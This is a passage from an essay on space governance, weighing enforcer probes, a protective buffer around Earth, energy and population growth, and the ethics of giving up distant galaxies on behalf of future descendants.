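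The proposal could protect Earth by preventing an attack from another star before it was launched. Inspectors might also detect an attempt to trigger vacuum decay, because a giant accelerator would be hard to hide from an inspector in the same star system. A treaty without inspectors would be much weaker. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests a "Planck Collider Treaty", modelled on the 1963 ban on nuclear tests, to stop civilisations from building accelerators that could destroy their surroundings. That treaty would help only if every later generation in every star system kept to it.

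The enforcers would have to leave with the first dangerous probes. If they left later, they might never catch up, or might arrive to find settlers strong enough to defeat them. Slow probes, or probes that could not copy themselves, could leave before the enforcers. Stone thinks faster ships could probably overtake a slow first mission and make its settlers follow the rules, unless the settlers had already built defences strong enough to resist.

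Forethought warns that its own plan might lock in a badly written code almost forever. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, and dangerous people could evade or rewrite one that was too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought therefore wants a long period of reflection before anyone settles the final wording.

A fault in the enforcers could also be catastrophic, because they would have overwhelming power everywhere. If they were identical, one bug could affect every settlement. Using many different designs would limit the damage from any one bug but increase the chance that at least one design was unsafe. Even if each enforcer had only a one in a trillion chance of ever failing, about 10 billion would fail if there were one in each of 10^22 star systems. Not every failure would lead to disaster, but a single one could be enough to allow vacuum decay.

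The enforcers would also need to watch people closely enough to find secret weapons and hidden launches, which some people would consider an unacceptable loss of privacy and freedom. Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. That would not help people near Earth, because the galaxies of the Local Group will never drift apart. Switching off would also end the protection against extreme suffering.

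Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the enforcers would stick to the narrow code. It is right to set this condition, because otherwise Earth would have replaced many distant neighbours who might threaten it with a single system of enforcers that would certainly be able to.

If the guarantee is possible, people on Earth could be protected from distant settlers without owning any distant stars. But a rule that protected property would not protect the woman's sunlight if the law gave all of the Sun's output to somebody else. The code would need to explicitly guarantee Earth's sunlight and orbit, and ban attacks on inhabited planets.

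Forethought would let people vote to add new prohibitions, and the enforcers would then update their rules. But settlers could heavily outvote the people on Earth and remove Earth's protection. Some clauses would therefore have to be ones that later votes couldn't change, which makes it even more important to get them right. People on Earth would have much less influence over the wording once the settlers no longer needed their permission to leave.

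### How far out Earth needs control

To stay safe within the Solar System, people on Earth would need more than written rules. They would need a lasting share of control over the Sun's output and the industry around it, though not ownership of everything, and inspectors who could detect a takeover in its early years. Several independent owners, each too weak to defeat the others together, would be safer for Earth than one owner who promised to be kind, provided that Earth's people could count on at least some of them as allies.

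The nearest stars matter mainly because Earth would have so little warning of an attack from there. If a missile travelled at 99% of the speed of light, Earth could see the launch about two weeks before impact if it came from the nearest star, a year before if it came from 100 light-years away, and ten years before if it came from 1,000. Earth could therefore benefit from a buffer zone that banned such weapons and contained stations to watch for launches. Earth would not need to own the stars in the zone, and settlers could still live there.

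Beyond that, ownership would do little for Earth's safety, because an owner in Lisbon would see events in her galaxy millions of years too late. But if vacuum decay is possible, the rules against triggering it would have to cover about one in eight of the galaxies that fast probes could reach, or roughly 500 million. Although she would have no use for any of those galaxies, her life could depend on what the probes carried when they left.

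80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that different groups could find it far harder to agree to ban a powerful weapon once they have rushed to settle space independently. It also suggests that governments may find it easier to be generous about places beyond the Solar System while nobody can reach them, because they care less about gains in the distant future. Governments will have more to lose by agreeing once one of them is ready to launch.

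## What the present generation can give up on behalf of descendants

People who give up their share of distant galaxies may also be giving it up for their descendants. In Portugal, by contrast, an heir who turns down an inheritance cannot change her mind later, but the law lets her children take her place. Settlers might fill the surrendered galaxies long before the descendants asked for them back. The descendants might ask because there were far more of them than their ancestors had expected, or because they wanted things their ancestors never did.

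### How long new stars could feed growth

The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as the world uses. If energy use grew by 1% a year, people would need the Sun's whole output after

ln(2 × 10^13) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 3,080 years.

At 1.7%, the growth rate in 2025, energy demand would take about 1,800 years to reach the Sun's total output. Growth of 1% doubles demand every 70 years, so people would need a second Sun 70 years after they began using all the output of the first, and four Suns 70 years after that. The table extends the calculation to the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach, using Ord's estimates of their light.

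| Source | Power (watts) | Years until 1% growth uses all of it | Time for light from Earth to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 3,080 | 8 minutes |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 5,630 | More than 50,000 years to the far side |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 | 7,710 | 100 billion years to 99% of them |

A probe that left today at the speed of light would cross less than a tenth of the Milky Way before people needed every reachable galaxy.

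Faster probes would not let supply keep up with demand that grows by a fixed percentage each year. Settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the time since they left. Whatever their speed, after t years the volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century, 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Demand that keeps growing by 1% a year therefore eventually exceeds the supply.

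Suppose settlers leave at the speed of light on the day people first use all of the Sun's output. There are about 10 stars within 10 light-years and 10 million within 1,000, so roughly r³/100 stars lie within r light-years. If each were as bright as the Sun, new stars would keep up with 1% annual growth for about 1,800 years, or about 900 if settlers travelled at a tenth of the speed of light. Both figures are overestimates, because the Milky Way is a flat disc and its average star gives off only about half as much light as the Sun. The neighbouring stars would therefore support growth for less time than the Sun alone already had.

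People on Earth would get little relief even then. If 10 billion people grew by 1% a year, 100 million would have to leave every year to keep the number on Earth constant. Accelerating just their bodies to a tenth of the speed of light and then stopping them would take about 6 × 10^24 joules, slightly more than all the sunlight Earth receives in a year. The Sun could supply that much, but housing the emigrants in orbit around it would take far less energy.

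### Falling birth rates and longer lives

Present trends point towards an eventual fall in the world's population. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In July 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive, the UN still expected that peak, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

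The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the decline to start much sooner. Their model has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. They studied 236 countries and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, add that where the number of children women have in their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered.

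Few population projections go beyond 2100, but IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes one that runs to 2300. In its central scenario, the population falls to about 4.2 billion, but the scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The central scenario assumes that women eventually have 1.75 children each, below the replacement rate of about 2.1. If that continued after 2300, fewer than a thousand people would be left about 2,500 years later. Such a long decline is no more believable than 3,000 years of steady growth, so these trends are a poor guide to the population sizes that matter for a permanent decision.

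The projections also assume that people keep dying of old age, but the woman in Lisbon is still healthy at 140. Suppose nobody died and each woman had 1.75 children. Each generation would be 87.5% as large as the one before, and the total population would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.875), or eight times the size of the first generation. With exactly two children each, a first generation of 3 billion would add another 3 billion people every 30 years. The population would take 200 billion years to reach the 20 quintillion people that Newberry thinks the Solar System could support. With three children each, it would take about 1,600 years.

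People with centuries of healthy life ahead of them might well have a third child. A minority could also change the outcome by itself. If a group of 10 million people grew by 1% a year while the other 10 billion stayed constant in number, the minority would outnumber the rest in about 700 years.

Population size is a weak reason to keep distant galaxies for our descendants. If the population stays level or shrinks, the Solar System is enough. If it grows by a constant percentage, it will outgrow the galaxies almost as soon as it outgrows the Solar System. Other stars would help for long only if the population grew very slowly for a very long time.

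### Descendants with other wants

In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents were content with a simple farming life and expected their children to be too. Justice William Douglas objected that some of the children had not been asked, and that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off important choices before their children are old enough to make them.

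People who gave up the galaxies because they had no use for them would be much like the Amish parents. Even if they were right about their own needs, their great-grandchildren might want those resources. The harm could also be harder to undo, since an Amish child who leaves at eighteen can still go back to school, whereas a descendant could not take back a galaxy where other people already lived.

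The chance that people's wants will change grows over time. If each generation on Earth had only a 1% chance of coming to want galaxies, this would more likely than not happen within 70 generations, or about 2,000 years. Even if descendants never wanted galaxies, that would not show that the present generation was entitled to give them up, because people often lose interest in what they know they cannot have.

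Later people may also differ from us in their biology, or have none. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, expect genetic drift alone to eventually make our descendants a different species, and note that people might engineer non-biological successors. Such successors could use far more of what their ancestors had given up. Newberry notes that Bostrom's estimate for the reachable universe rises from 10^35 lives to at least 10^58 if people can live as software. A biological generation that judged the galaxies by its own needs could therefore greatly underestimate their value to descendants who live as software.

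Parents may still decide some things for their children. Every generation builds cities, fells forests and signs treaties, and none can leave every possibility open. In 1989, the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed a more modest duty to avoid unduly restricting the options that later generations have for pursuing their own values. Whether giving up the galaxies would be an undue restriction depends on what people would have to sacrifice to keep them available.

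One small sacrifice is to give every commitment an expiry date. Forethought recommends this for decisions about space and quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought cites the success of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined more readily because the first terms were temporary.

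Jefferson's principle counts against permanent claims as much as permanent renunciations, because a generation that divided up every galaxy for good would also be deciding for everyone after it. But an expiry date protects descendants only if nobody does anything irreversible while the agreement lasts. If people on Earth gave up their claims for 20 years and settlers launched in the third year, the claims would return to people who could no longer use them.

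### What waiting would cost

The expansion of space slowly carries galaxies out of our reach. Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. That is about three galaxies a year by his count, and slightly less than one by Armstrong and Sandberg's. If we waited a million years, we would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies. We would lose about 2% in 100 million years and about 20% in a billion. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. The percentages are almost the same for slow and fast probes.

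Small improvements would make up for long delays. The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of a probe's speed, so going from 80% to 81% of the speed of light would add 3.8%, as much as people would lose by waiting 190 million years. If a million years of thought had a one in 5,000 chance of doubling the good people did with the galaxies, the expected gain would equal the 0.02% lost by waiting. This is an example of what economists call option value, the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until one knows more.

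These figures assume that dark energy, which makes the expansion accelerate, stays constant. A universe has a horizon of this kind only if its expansion keeps accelerating (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025), and astronomers are no longer sure that ours will. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports 3 to 4 sigma evidence that dark energy varies, from a survey of more than 20 million galaxies combined with other data. Physicists usually want 5 sigma to call something a discovery, and *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) says that new physics still needs to be separated from measurement errors. For now, the expansion is still accelerating, according to Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026).

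If dark energy faded enough, Ord notes, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies people could eventually reach, and they would lose even less by waiting. But *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could tear galaxies apart. Either would set a deadline for launching, though astronomers would probably have a very long time to discover it first.

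People lose this little by waiting only if everybody waits. If people on Earth waited while others launched, they could lose nearly everything to the first settlers, who might keep whatever they reached. Better technology would help latecomers somewhat. Olson points out that probes travelling at 51% of the speed of light would reach the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years ahead of probes travelling at 50%. By the same arithmetic, the faster probes could leave a thousand years later and still arrive first anywhere more than about 25,000 light-years away. But the first settlers may already travel close to the speed of light, which leaves little room for improvement. And whoever controls the Solar System's industry by then might not let anyone else launch.

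Descendants would be safer if everyone agreed to reserve some galaxies for them, as in proposals to release space in stages. Nearer galaxies would suit this better, because the most distant ones go out of reach first. After 10 billion years, only galaxies within 58% of the present maximum distance would still be reachable, about a fifth of the present volume. A reserve extending halfway to that maximum would contain an eighth of the galaxies reachable today, and all of them would still be reachable then. It would also cover the whole region from which vacuum decay could destroy Earth, so keeping it empty would prevent dangerous experiments there.

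Settlers with linear preferences would strongly object to losing an eighth of the galaxies, even temporarily. A reserve of 1% would extend about a fifth of the way out and still contain about 40 million galaxies by the lower count. The light from its stars would go unused in the meantime, but Ord calculates that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. If later people learned to get energy from the remaining mass, for example by dropping it into black holes, the energy already lost as starlight would matter little to them.

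Like any other rule over that distance, a reserve would need reliable enforcers, in this case for billions of years.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Suppose that people on Earth give up the galaxies, and a man born 3,000 years later wishes they hadn't. It is hard to establish that they harmed him, even if it seems obvious, because he might never have been born had they chosen differently. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had met a month later, they would have had a different child.

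A decision about the galaxies would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After enough generations, no one alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. A descendant who complains about the decision therefore owes their existence to it, and if their life is worth living, the decision has not made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

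It doesn't affect people who are already alive when the decision is made, and many of them may live for a long time afterward. If people can live for a million years, some of those who regret giving up the galaxies will have made the decision themselves, and others will have been children at the time.

One answer for everyone born later is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to have a child and sell it into slavery. The child would not exist without the contract and might have a life worth living, yet hardly anyone would excuse the parents. Similarly, if everyone is born with an equal claim to things that nobody made, the man's ancestors gave away something that was his. But Kavka's case is persuasive largely because slavery is so terrible, whereas the man may be free, healthy and rich. Someone who thinks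 people are entitled only to enough would say nobody has wronged him.

Parfit thought that a choice can be worse even if it harms no one. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the other people would have had. On this view, the man's ancestors made a mistake if their descendants would have lived better with the galaxies than without them, which depends on whether biological people's wants are satiable.

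If the number of people also differs, the answer depends on whether creating happy people is good in itself. It is not on a person-affecting view, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) describe in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On the total view, every additional happy life makes the world better. Newberry estimates that the future would hold about 10^27 lives if people settled only the Solar System, compared with Bostrom's 10^35. Leaving the rest of the reachable universe empty would therefore lose all but one in 100 million of the possible biological lives, though nobody would suffer this loss because those people would never exist.

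On the total view, however, it doesn't matter whose descendants they are. If Earth's families gave up the galaxies to settlers who had equally good lives there, the total would be the same. Baum and colleagues also mention views on which what matters is average wellbeing, or humanity's survival at any population size. The table compares what each view implies for people who stay on Earth.

| What matters | Others settle the galaxies and live well | The galaxies stay empty |
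|---|---|---|
| The wellbeing of people who would exist either way | A loss only to people already alive who come to want a share | The same |
| Equal claims from birth | A loss to every descendant on Earth | A loss to them only if they may not go |
| Total wellbeing | No loss if the settlers are as numerous and happy as Earth's descendants would have been | A vast loss, but to nobody who ever exists |
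| Average wellbeing | No loss unless it makes people on Earth less happy | A loss only if settlers would have been happier than people on Earth |
| Humanity's survival | No loss if the settlers count as human | A loss if people on Earth later die out |

Exclusion is a loss to distant descendants in particular only if people have claims from birth. Someone who rejects such claims can still regret the exclusion, but mainly on behalf of people alive at the time or because the settlers may use the galaxies badly. Views that give suffering extra weight could even favour leaving the galaxies empty, since some people there might be miserable.

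### Whether the settlers count as descendants

Baum and colleagues define human civilisation as any that traces back to people alive now, including one led by machines that those people or their descendants designed. By this definition, humanity isn't excluded from the galaxies, because some of its descendants leave while others stay at home, much as some families sailed to America and others stayed in Europe.

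This is a good reply to anyone who cares about the total number of happy lives or the survival of the species, provided that the settlers are conscious and live well, but a poor one to someone who asks about particular people. If a grandfather leaves his whole estate to one grandchild, the money stays in the family, but the other grandchildren get nothing. Baum and colleagues also chose their definition for convenience, to avoid repeatedly asking whether a distant civilisation was still human, and not to decide who inherits what.

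How many of today's families the settlers descend from would depend partly on when they left. If a few hundred people departed this century, almost nobody now alive would have descendants among them. Over time, families mix. A person's family tree has 2^33 places 33 generations back, or about a thousand years ago, which is more than the number of people alive today. The same ancestors fill many of those places, so thorough mixing might take several thousand years. After that, most people now living whose family lines survived could be ancestors of both the settlers and those who stayed. Ord's figures suggest that a delay of 10,000 years would lose only about one galaxy in 500,000. But settlers who had been software from the start would have no human ancestors, however long everyone waited.
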